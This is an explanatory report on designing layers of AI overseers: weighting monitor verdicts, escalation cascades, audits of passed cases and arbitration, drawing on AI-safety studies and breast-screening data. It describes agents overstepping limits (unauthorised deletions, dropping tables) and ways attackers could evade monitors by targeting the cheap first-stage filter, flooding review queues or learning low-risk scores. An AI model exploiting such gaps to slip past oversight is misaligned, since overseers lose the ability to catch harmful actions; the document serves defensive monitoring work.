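Confidence weighting typically fails when a confidently wrong overseer outweighs a less confident one that is right. Suppose the filter in the disk-space case flags the deletion with 85% confidence, and the reasoning model passes it with 99% confidence. Ignoring base rates and the harm from each kind of error, the pass outweighs the flag by 2.00 to 0.75 in base-10 log-odds. It would take three filters, each 85% confident, to stop the command.

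If the reasoning model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, its pass should get a weight of 0.60, and the single filter's verdict should have outweighed it. No one could spot the mistake from the records, because the combined verdict would be "harmless" with about 95% confidence. A designer who sends only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore not send this one.

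*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of overconfidence in most of the 14 models tested. The models judged 350 pairs of answers from the JudgeBench benchmark, in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong, and gave their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the verdicts by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs, and its average gap was 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was right on 77%, with a gap of 12 points.

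High confidence was sometimes almost no evidence that a verdict was right. Llama-3.3-70B gave a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale for 43% of the pairs, and was right on only 54% of those. A vote weighted by a stated confidence of 95% would count at odds of 19 to 1, although the real odds that these verdicts were right were barely better than even.

Two alternatives to stated confidence didn't solve the problem. One was to ask each model the same question ten times and count how often it repeated its answer, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The other was to read the probability that the model assigned to its final answer. For GPT-4.1, the gap was 26 points with stated confidence and about 35 with either alternative.

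The researchers then compared several ways of combining the judges' verdicts.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80.0% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 80.0% |
| As above, with extra weight for near-certain votes | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B reads all verdicts and explanations, then decides | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o does the same | 49.7% |

Weighting by confidence didn't improve on a plain majority, but this was a weak test of the theory because the researchers added up the confidences themselves, not the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, one judge at 99% still loses to two at 51%, so the result will usually match the majority. The version with extra weight for near-certain votes got six more pairs right. The gain is small, but it suggests that the confidences contained some information despite being inflated. If every judge exaggerates by a similar amount, the more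 confident one may still be more likely to be right. Weighting is riskier when one judge exaggerates much more than the rest.

Letting Qwen3-235B-A22B read the explanations worked best. It departed from the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases. GPT-4o did much worse in the same role, departing from the majority 118 times and being right in only 6.

Verdicts can also be weighted by each judge's past accuracy instead of stated confidence, but this barely helped Kohli's panel. It added 0.2 percentage points on the main dataset and nothing on the other three. The judges' accuracies on the main dataset ranged only from 64% to 72%, so there was little to distinguish them.

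### Severe and lenient monitors

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how differently models can use the same scale. Apollo, which develops monitors for AI agents, had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding agents at work, using written criteria and a scale from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). The records came from real sessions into which an AI model had inserted a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion.

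In one case, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full process on live company data, making changes that were hard to reverse. Apollo's reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another case, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2. Opus 4.8 gave it 3, GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8.

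If a score of 7 triggered an alert, GPT-5.5 would raise one in both cases and Opus 4.8 in neither. Part of this disagreement would come from how severely each model scores, and a designer could reduce it by adjusting their scores to a common scale. A single correction for each model may not be enough, since some models overrate minor failures and underrate serious ones. Replacing a monitor with its successor can also shift the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the live-data case at 5, while Sonnet 4.6 had scored it at 2.

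Averaging scores from different models brought the result closer to the reference scores. This worked better than averaging several runs of one model, because repetition cancels random variation but not a consistent tendency to score harshly or leniently. The average of two cheap models was often closer to the reference scores than the score of a single expensive one. The cheap pair that Apollo Research recommends costs 4.4 cents per case, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 4.8.

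The best combinations always used models from different companies. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Kohli found much less difference between same-company and cross-company pairs. The results may differ because models from the same company rate the seriousness of failures similarly, which would affect severity scores more than answers to factual questions.

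Apollo measured agreement with reference scores, which aren't necessarily correct. Several AI models produced those scores, but they knew which failure had been inserted, and the researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand. Apollo also chose the best combinations using the same cases on which it reported their performance, so the gains are upper bounds. Even so, they were modest. On a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking of the failures by severity, the best single model scored 0.90 and the best group of three scored 0.92.

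How well a monitor's ranking matched the reference also varied with the type of failure, by up to about 0.15 on the same measure. Most monitors did best on unwanted deletions and worst on ignored instructions, so a designer may need separate weights for each type of failure.

### A cheap probe with more than half the weight

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of weighted verdicts in a production system, Anthropic's safeguard against requests for help with weapons. The version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines a probe with a separate classifier trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.

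The probe scores every conversation as the model writes its answer. To prevent one odd word from triggering it, the system averages its scores over recent text. When the result exceeds a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the conversation to the classifier. The final score is then

0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score

Both scores are log-odds, as in Nitzan and Paroush's formula, so the more expensive overseer doesn't automatically overrule the cheaper one. Suppose the probe's score corresponds to a 90% chance of harm and the classifier's to 20%. The classifier alone would pass the conversation, but the combined score corresponds to about 64%. Whether that leads to a refusal depends on the threshold for the final score.

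A weight of 0.55 doesn't necessarily give the probe more influence than the classifier, because the classifier's scores can move the total further, despite their smaller weight, if they vary more widely. The exact weights seem to matter little, as equal weights did almost as well in Anthropic's tests. That result fits the theory that overseers of similar quality should have similar weights, since the probe alone was nearly as good as the classifier at detecting harmful exchanges.

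The combination was much better than either overseer alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the safeguards. It also beat a pair of separate classifiers that took more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's and classifier's scores being less correlated than those of the two classifiers. This fits the earlier finding that a probe and a text classifier each catch things the other misses. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure its performance, which would normally exaggerate the gain. Since equal weights did nearly as well, the exaggeration is probably small. In AI control, the study of safeguards for AI systems that may be working against their overseers, *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* likewise shows that combining two monitors under a budget can beat either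 alone.

Anthropic compared the new system with three earlier designs.

| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
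| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the final saving in compute came from replacing the first stage with a probe. In the third design, that stage was a small classifier that had to read all traffic. It used about 77% of the compute, even though it was a third of the size of the larger classifier. The probe does the same job with almost no compute.

Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic for a month, recording what it would have refused without actually refusing anything. It would have refused one request in 2,000 (0.05%), so fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations that the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had reported for its original classifiers, but it is still about two-thirds of the rate for the last-generation system in the table. The third design refused even less.

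For the other main test, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past the safeguards. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked for all eight.

A single discovery is too little evidence to rank the designs. A 95% confidence interval for the new system's rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all three earlier designs. The test conditions, including some of the questions and the rewards, also changed between designs. The tests on recorded exchanges are better evidence that combining the two scores helps, though they can't show how the system would perform against methods nobody had tried yet.

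## Escalation: when the cheap overseer may only pass a case upward

Anthropic's probe helps make the final decision on the conversations it escalates. In many other designs, the cheap overseer has escalation-only authority, which means it can let a case through or escalate it, but only the expensive overseer's verdict counts for escalated cases. This arrangement is attractive because a crude filter can never stop useful work on its own, and the expensive overseer reads only a fraction of the traffic.

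### A pass that nobody reviews

If the cheap overseer escalates every case it flags and no others, the system blocks an action only when both overseers flag it, just as under the both-flag rule. In the running example, the pair makes the same mistakes as if both overseers checked everything, but the expensive overseer reads 882 actions instead of 10,000.

The match is exact only if the expensive overseer judges an escalated case as it would have without the referral. A person who knows that a filter flagged the case may look harder for a problem, or may barely look if the filter has already raised fifty false alarms.

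The cheap overseer cannot block an action, but if it approves one, the expensive overseer never reviews it. The pair therefore misses every harmful action that the cheap overseer misses, however good the expensive one is. Here, the cheap overseer misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions, and the expensive overseer misses another 4.5 of those escalated to it.

A designer should therefore make a first-stage overseer much more cautious than one that decides alone. The cautious filter from the discussion of weights flags 99% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones. It would stop too many harmless actions if it could block, but it makes a good first stage.

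| Arrangement | Actions the expensive overseer reads | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive overseer checks everything | 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 349 |
| Original cheap overseer escalates its flags | 882 | 85.5 | 8 | 733 |
| Cautious filter escalates its flags | 2,079 | 94 | 20 | 317 |

The last column counts each miss as 50 false alarms and leaves out the cost of the checks. With the cautious filter in front, the expensive overseer does slightly better than when it checks everything, and reads about a fifth as much. The filter prevents 79 false alarms but adds about one miss.

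Cunningham and colleagues found a similar effect in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* when they put cheap overseers in front of their strongest classifier. The pair was often slightly better than the strong classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two made different errors, so a cheap overseer with a low threshold for escalation removed many more false alarms than correct flags. The best cheap overseers also cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. However, the attacks in the test were recorded from people attacking other safeguards. A real attacker could concentrate on the cheap overseer, because the strong classifier never sees a request that the cheap one lets through.

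### Claude Code's second stage

Claude Code's auto mode is a good example because Anthropic has published its error rates with and without the second stage. It also affects many people, since it is now the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The two stages receive the same prompt apart from its final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation in the second. When Anthropic described the design in March 2026, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second stage costs more to run only because it reasons before it answers.

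| | Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of the filter's flags that the second stage overturns | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. For example, the filter caught 93.4% of the 52 real overreaching actions and the full pipeline caught 83%, so the second stage discarded about 11% of the filter's correct flags (10.4 / 93.4).

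Whether the second stage should be able to overturn flags depends on the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage removes about 81 false alarms and adds 0.104 misses per 1,000 actions, so letting it overturn flags is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 100 is harmful, that threshold falls to about 77 times.

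If an agent has access to valuable data, missing a harmful action could plausibly be 780 times as bad as a false alarm. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic reckons that a false alarm typically leads to a single retry. Losing a production database could easily be worse than 780 retries. But false alarms also accumulate. A person has to take over once a session reaches twenty denials, which would happen after about 235 harmless checked actions with the filter alone and about 5,000 with both stages. One solution is to use different rules for different harms, as auto mode already does for leaks of code and secrets.

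The figure of 780 is very uncertain because it depends on only five or six extra misses out of 52 actions. If the second stage wrongly released five, a 95% confidence interval for the share it releases runs from about 3% to 21%, which puts the limit between about 390 and 2,500 false alarms. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample contains no harmful actions that everyone overlooked. The synthetic attempts are more numerous and would raise the limit to about 2,100, but they cover only one kind of harm.

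In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Reasoning may discard some correct flags because a model that looks for signs of consent will sometimes infer consent that the user didn't give. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

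The classifier has changed since March. Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught.

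### Letting the cheap overseer decide the clear cases

Auto mode sends even the most obvious cases its filter catches to the second stage, which can release them. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind instead gives the probe two thresholds, and the language model decides only the requests that score between them.

The right thresholds depend on when a second verdict could be useful. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, a check by the expensive overseer is a hundredth as bad as a false alarm, the expensive overseer's error rates are those in the running example, and the two overseers err independently. If the probe's score implies a 40% chance of harm, the odds of harm would stay above 1 to 50 even if the expensive overseer passed the request, so the system should block it without a check. The same is true whenever the chance of harm is above about 28%. Below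 about 0.04%, the expected benefit of a check is too small to justify it. The probe should therefore escalate only when the chance of harm is between these two values.

That range is far from symmetrical around 50%, so Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds separately. They treat a symmetrical band around the probe's usual threshold as a simple but inferior method.

The design was tested on requests for help with cyberattacks, using a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. The weighted error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.64% for the selected probe. When the probe sent 8% of requests to Flash, the pair had a lower error than either alone. A pairing could also beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost.

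Pro was the worse model to pair with the probe at every level of spending, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning. A designer who automatically escalated cases to the most expensive model would have spent more and got worse decisions.

Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model raised the error rate. Presumably the probe was already right about most of those cases, and the language model introduced new mistakes. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the test doesn't establish the best amount of escalation, or even that the pair makes fewer errors than Flash. The evidence that the pair is cheaper than Flash is much stronger.

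The probe could be trusted with the clear cases because it was nearly as accurate as the language model. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested the same arrangement with a much weaker first stage, a filter with 847 fixed text patterns. The filter flagged or cleared each step of a coding agent's work when it was confident, and a language model judged the rest. The test used 108 runs in which the agent did something harmful and 108 matching runs in which it did not.

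| Overseer | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Filter decides confident cases, model decides the rest | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The pair caught fewer harmful runs than either member did alone. The filter's patterns matched code that is common in harmless work, and in the harmful runs the filter fired on average five steps before anything had gone wrong. Its confidence was therefore weak evidence that a run was harmful.

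If the filter had only been able to escalate the runs it flagged to the language model, the pair would have flagged at most 5.6% of harmless runs, the language model's rate on its own. The pair would also have caught at most 86.1% of harmful runs, because the filter missed the rest. Designers should test the reliability of a filter's flags before letting it block runs, and separately test the reliability of its passes before letting it clear them.

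### Clearing cases but never condemning them

In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition for clearing a case. They studied alarms in simulated city water networks, where an unusual reading can come from a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, a broken sensor or a harmless change in demand. A fast model called Jev classified each six-hour record in about a second. If it flagged a possible attack or physical fault, the case went to a slower language model. If it classified the record as a broken sensor or a change in demand, the system cleared the case only if a small set of hand-written rules agreed.

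On new test data, this screen settled 35% to 38% of the cases. The accuracy of the whole system, averaged over the four possible causes, stayed about the same as when the language model reviewed everything. Accepting Jev's benign verdicts without requiring the rules to agree would have cleared an average of 8.4 physical faults per test set, compared with 1.9 when the rules had to agree. Of the eight test sets, six had about 50 physical faults and two had 10.

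The average hid a more serious problem, which was that the screen cleared attacks. In one test set, which contained new kinds of events designed to resemble other causes, 21 of the 76 cases it cleared were attacks. The slow reviewer had treated some of these as suspicious, but it recognised few of them as attacks, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With the screen in place, the number of attacks that received any verdict other than benign fell from 20 to 15 out of 50 with one reviewer, and from 30 to 23 with another. That loss would matter to a utility concerned mainly with attacks.

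Under an either-flag rule, an action passes only if two cheap overseers both pass it, and otherwise it is escalated. Suppose the designer in the running example adds a second cheap overseer with the same error rates as the first. If the two err independently, the expensive overseer reads about 1,620 actions, and the system catches 94 harmful ones with 15 false alarms. That is about as good as the single cautious filter, with fewer expensive checks. If the cheap pair's misses have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among AI judges, the system catches only about 91 harmful actions.

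### When too many cases go up

A cautious first stage can overwhelm the overseer above it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the burden. They wanted to find the few correct solutions among many wrong ones that AI models had proposed for hard mathematical problems, but the same formula applies to harmful actions:

cases escalated per harmful action escalated = 1 + (harmless actions × false-alarm rate) / (harmful actions × catch rate)

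With the original cheap overseer, the number of escalations per harmful action caught is 1 + (9,900 × 8%) / (100 × 90%), or 9.8. This rises to about 90 if only 0.1% of actions are harmful, and to about 890 at 0.01%. The total number of escalations hardly changes, since nearly all of them are false alarms, but far fewer of them involve harmful actions.

Speed can create the same problem. Mu and colleagues estimate that their language model could review 80 to 120 cases an hour through one stream of requests, while Jev could screen about 2,500. If Jev ran at full speed and settled a third of its cases, it would escalate at least 14 times as many as the language model could review. Mu and colleagues expect only dozens of cases an hour even in a serious incident, so a water company may never have this problem, but a company that monitors millions of conversations easily could.

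When reviewers can't keep up with the queue, the system applies its default to the unreviewed actions instead of the rule the designer chose. Suppose the reviewers in the running example have time for only half of the 882 escalated actions. If the system blocks the rest, it catches about 88 harmful actions but raises 400 false alarms, because the cheap overseer is effectively deciding half of its flags. If the system lets the rest through, it raises only 4 false alarms but catches only 43 harmful actions. An attacker could cause the overload deliberately by flooding the queue with suspicious but harmless requests.

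After repeated denials, auto mode's last step is to hand over to a person. If the agent is running without an interface for asking one, Claude Code ends the process.

Raising the first stage's threshold would shorten the queue but also let more harm through unseen. Nie and colleagues therefore fix a maximum share of valuable cases that the filter may wrongly discard, then remove as many worthless ones as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson method again, with the limit on misses instead of false alarms. With the limit at 5%, a filter that took repeated votes from one model removed 38% of the wrong solutions to a set of competition problems, and adding votes eventually stopped helping. A filter in which the model first proposed specific errors and then checked each one removed 70%. Training the checking step raised this to 90%, so the experts had to read a tenth of the wrong solutions.

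The researchers used the known answers to keep each filter within the limit. An operator would have to set the threshold on earlier cases and hope that new cases were similar. For harmful actions, those earlier cases must include some that the filter passed.

### Misses that leave no disagreement

A harmful case is harder to find later if the cheap overseer lets it through than if the expensive one releases it after escalation. The escalated case leaves a recorded disagreement that someone can examine, but the other looks the same as thousands of harmless ones.

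*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests overseers on 102 tasks in which a user asks a coding agent to run an ordinary tool in a project, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command. When the researchers ran auto mode's two-stage classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's own model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In one of them, the user asked for a database migration, and the agent ran the project's migration command, which also dropped three tables.

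A second stage that reads the same text cannot solve this problem, because nothing in the text distinguishes the dangerous command from its harmless twin. Stricter judgement doesn't solve it either. A language model given the whole conversation and nothing else reduced the harm but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

Wu and colleagues instead ran each command in a disposable copy of the project and gave the overseer a short report of what had changed. Replacing auto mode's classifier with this system, while keeping the agent and the overseer's model the same, cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On another benchmark, the report raised the cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. None of the tools in these tests tried to detect the disposable copy or delay the damage, as a real attacker's might. Even so, better evidence helped far more here than a second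 look at the same evidence could have.

Some actions are exempt even from the cheap overseer's review. Each exemption acts as a very cheap overseer whose approval is final. Claude Code's classifier does not check file searches or edits inside the project folder, because Anthropic considers them harmless or easy to reverse. Users can also add rules that approve other commands in advance. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier, but it still applies narrower ones.

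### Judging a filter by the cases it sent on

In an escalation-only system, the expensive overseer or a person reviews only the cases that the cheap overseer flagged. These reviews can determine which flags were correct, but not how many harmful actions the cheap overseer missed, because the misses are all among the cases it did not flag. In the running example, a review of every escalated action would find 90 harmful ones, all flagged by the cheap overseer, so its catch rate would appear to be 100% when it is really 90%.

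This mistake is called verification bias. It arises when investigators check some verdicts more often than others and then treat the checked cases as representative of all cases. For example, the NBA, the American professional basketball league, publishes reviews of its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games. According to *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), these reviews cover every foul the referees called but only some of the moments when they called nothing. The reviews can therefore show fairly well how often referees penalise a fair play, but estimating how many fouls they miss requires an assumption about how many of those the reviewers caught.

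Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use has a related weakness. It covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. The results leave out any harm those systems missed, and the comparison is biased if they missed more of it in one mode than in the other.

The usual correction is to audit a random sample of the cases that the cheap overseer did not escalate. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for programs that search medical records for patients with a particular condition. Doctors review every patient the program flags and a simple random sample of those it does not. Each miss they find in the sample counts as several in the whole group, for instance as three if they reviewed one unflagged patient in three.

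The audit has to be large because misses are rare among the passes. In the running example, the cheap overseer passes 9,118 actions, of which 10 are harmful, or about one in 912. If an auditor draws *n* passed actions at random from a long stream of similar traffic, the chance of finding no misses is

(1 − 1/912)ⁿ

An operator must audit about 2,700 passed actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If harm were ten times rarer, the operator would have to audit about 27,500.

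Finding one miss proves that misses occur but is little help in estimating how many there are. Suppose the operator audits 2,730 of the 9,118 passes and finds three misses, which is the expected number. Each represents 3.3 actions, so the estimate is 10 misses in total and a catch rate of 90%. Tang and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of about 78% to 96%. Such an audit could reveal that a filter had stopped working but could not distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one. The operator can narrow the interval by continuing the audits and pooling the results, as long as neither the filter nor the traffic changes much.

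The expensive overseer can do the first reading of the audited actions. With 2,730 audits on top of the 882 escalated actions, it would still read little more than a third of the traffic. But it would flag about 27 harmless actions in the audit sample along with the three or so real misses. A person would have to settle these disagreements, or the estimate of misses would be ten times too high.

Tang and colleagues assume that the final review is always right, which is a strong assumption for AI overseers. If the auditor reads only the text that the filter read, it will also pass a migration command that secretly drops tables, and the audit will find no error. Auditors should therefore have evidence that the filter lacked. They review an action after it has run, so they can check whether the tables are still there.

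An operator who knows roughly where the misses are can audit fewer actions. Suppose the tenth of passed actions with the highest risk scores contains seven of the ten misses. Auditing about 390 actions from that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Tang and colleagues use a first random sample to decide whether to concentrate a second sample in this way. In their simulations, this gave more precise estimates when misses clustered at certain risk scores but helped little when the scores were uninformative.

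A first sample can also show whether to audit flagged or passed cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a check of 350 records that an AI model had labelled for a statistical study. The check found 62 misses and only 8 false alarms, so the method directed the next round of audits at unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule that reduced the misses, a similar check found 28 misses and 12 false alarms, and the method divided the next round between flagged and unflagged records.

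Part of the audit should always be a random sample of all passed cases, including those with the lowest scores. If an attacker has learned to get low scores from the filter, the attacker's cases will be among those that look safest, and an operator who audits only borderline cases will never see them.

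## Third opinions on disputed cases

An operator who relies on escalation needs audits to find the cheap overseer's misses. Arbitration exposes many of them at once, because two overseers judge every case and a third, the arbiter, decides the cases on which they disagree. However, the expensive overseer must then check every case.

In the running example, the cheap and expensive overseers disagree about 889 of the 10,000 actions, 14 of them harmful. If the arbiter is as accurate as the expensive overseer and errs independently of both, the system catches 98.8 of the 100 harmful actions and raises about 17 false alarms. A majority vote among the three would give the same result, but the arbiter would have to check all 10,000 actions instead of 889.

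Disputed cases are probably harder than the rest, so a real arbiter may do much worse. If it caught only 60% of the disputed harmful actions and wrongly flagged 10% of the disputed harmless ones, the system would catch about 94 harmful actions and raise about 95 false alarms, which is about as good as the expensive overseer alone. Upholding every disputed flag is equivalent to the either-flag rule, and dismissing every disputed flag is equivalent to the both-flag rule.

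To measure an arbiter's accuracy, we need to know which disputed cases were really harmful. Breast screening provides unusually good evidence on arbiters' accuracy because later diagnoses often show which reader was right.

### Two readers for every mammogram

In many European breast screening programmes, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. A recall is equivalent to a block. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm that causes anxiety and may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

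An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening programme finds no cancer and before the next routine screening. Interval cancers help to reveal what screening missed, but many were not visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 37.

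*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres, which used arbitration when the two readers disagreed.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader's flag is enough | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had spotted. Compared with the first reader alone, double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled 5,432 fewer women. Two equally good readers could not have achieved both just by combining their verdicts, as Thomopoulos and colleagues proved for detectors. Arbitration differs because the arbiter adds a third opinion.

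The 627 extra cancers were smaller on average and likely to be lower grade, so finding them early may have mattered less. The study counted only cancers that screening detected, so the total of 7,055 leaves out any that arbiters wrongly dismissed.

### What happens after a dismissal

Norwegian records include what happened to the women whom radiologists sent home. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. In Norway, two radiologists each score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the two discuss the case at a consensus meeting and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree.

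Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) came from disputed readings. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), an earlier Norwegian study of about a million screenings, found almost the same share, 23.6%, although readers disagreed about only 5.3% of screenings. Recalling women only when both readers flagged them would have missed nearly a quarter of these cancers.

In the later study, a flag was still evidence of risk after a consensus meeting had overruled it. The meetings dismissed 30,242 cases, and 117 of those women had an interval cancer within two years. That is about one in 260, compared with one in 595 among women whom both readers had passed. After adjusting for age and whether it was a woman's first screening, Martiniussen and colleagues found that the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for the dismissed cases.

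But it is weak evidence. The next round of screening found cancer in another 277 of the dismissed women. Even if all 394 cancers had been detectable at the first screening, recalling all the dismissed women would have meant about 76 needless recalls for each cancer found. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest personalised follow-up instead. Similarly, an agent's operator could let a disputed action proceed but keep a backup or review the rest of the session more closely.

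Arbitration looks less attractive in a Dutch screening programme that had recalled women without sending disputes to an arbiter. Researchers later asked a third radiologist to judge the disputed readings from 84,927 mammograms. When the original readers could not see each other's verdicts, arbitration would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2%, but it would also have cut sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 83.2% to 76.0%. By these figures, arbitration would have prevented about 16 needless recalls for each additional cancer missed. The researchers judged the loss of sensitivity too great.

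One possible reason for the difference is that Dutch readers raise fewer false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, another Dutch study, the second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, or about 7 recalls for each extra cancer. The English second readers flagged 11,562 women whom the first reader had passed, about 18 for each extra cancer found. When a flag from only one reader is already fairly reliable, an arbiter can prevent fewer needless recalls and is more likely to dismiss a real cancer. The Dutch arbitration was also only an exercise, and radiologists may decide differently when they know their answer won't affect a patient.

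Double reading seems to reduce misses despite arbiters' mistakes. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) combined three studies and found 172 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with double reading followed by arbitration or consensus, and 220 with a single reader. The studies are old, and the effect on needless recalls was uncertain.

### Hiding the first verdict

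Arbitration works only if the overseers reveal their disagreements. A second reader who can see the first verdict may go along with it, and then no dispute reaches the arbiter. Some programmes prevent this by hiding the first verdict from the second reader (blinding).

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded second readers in records from 1,119,191 English women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. Seeing that the first reader had passed a woman had no such influence. Among women attending for the first time, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that verdict.

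Second readers who know that the first reader flagged a case may feel that ignoring the flag is risky, or may look harder at the suspicious area. Either way, some false alarms skip arbitration because the second reader agrees with them. Centres with blinded second readers recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because first readers at these centres also recalled fewer women, even though they had no earlier verdict to see at any centre. However, the result was similar at six centres that used both methods.

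Blinding also increases the arbiter's workload. In the Dutch data, disputed readings led to 57% of recalls when readers were blinded to each other and 29% when they were not. Hiding AI overseers' verdicts from one another will therefore probably produce more disputes, and the increase would not be a sign that the overseers have become less accurate.

Whether the arbiter should see the earlier verdicts is a harder question, because they are useful evidence. In the running example, a lone flag from the expensive overseer is roughly 16 times as likely to be right as one from the cheap overseer. An arbiter who knows which overseer raised the flag can use this, but may defer to an overseer with a good reputation without examining the case.

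Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how knowing the source of an opinion affects a reviewer. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women with the first reader's marks already on them, and could accept, remove or add to those marks. The researchers randomly disclosed or withheld whether the first reader was a person or an AI system. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

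The radiologists were also more sceptical of AI. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Most of the benefit came from removing the AI's false alarms, but the radiologists also dismissed 13 of its correct findings. Starting with the AI still produced fewer correct final decisions than starting with a person (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists removed.

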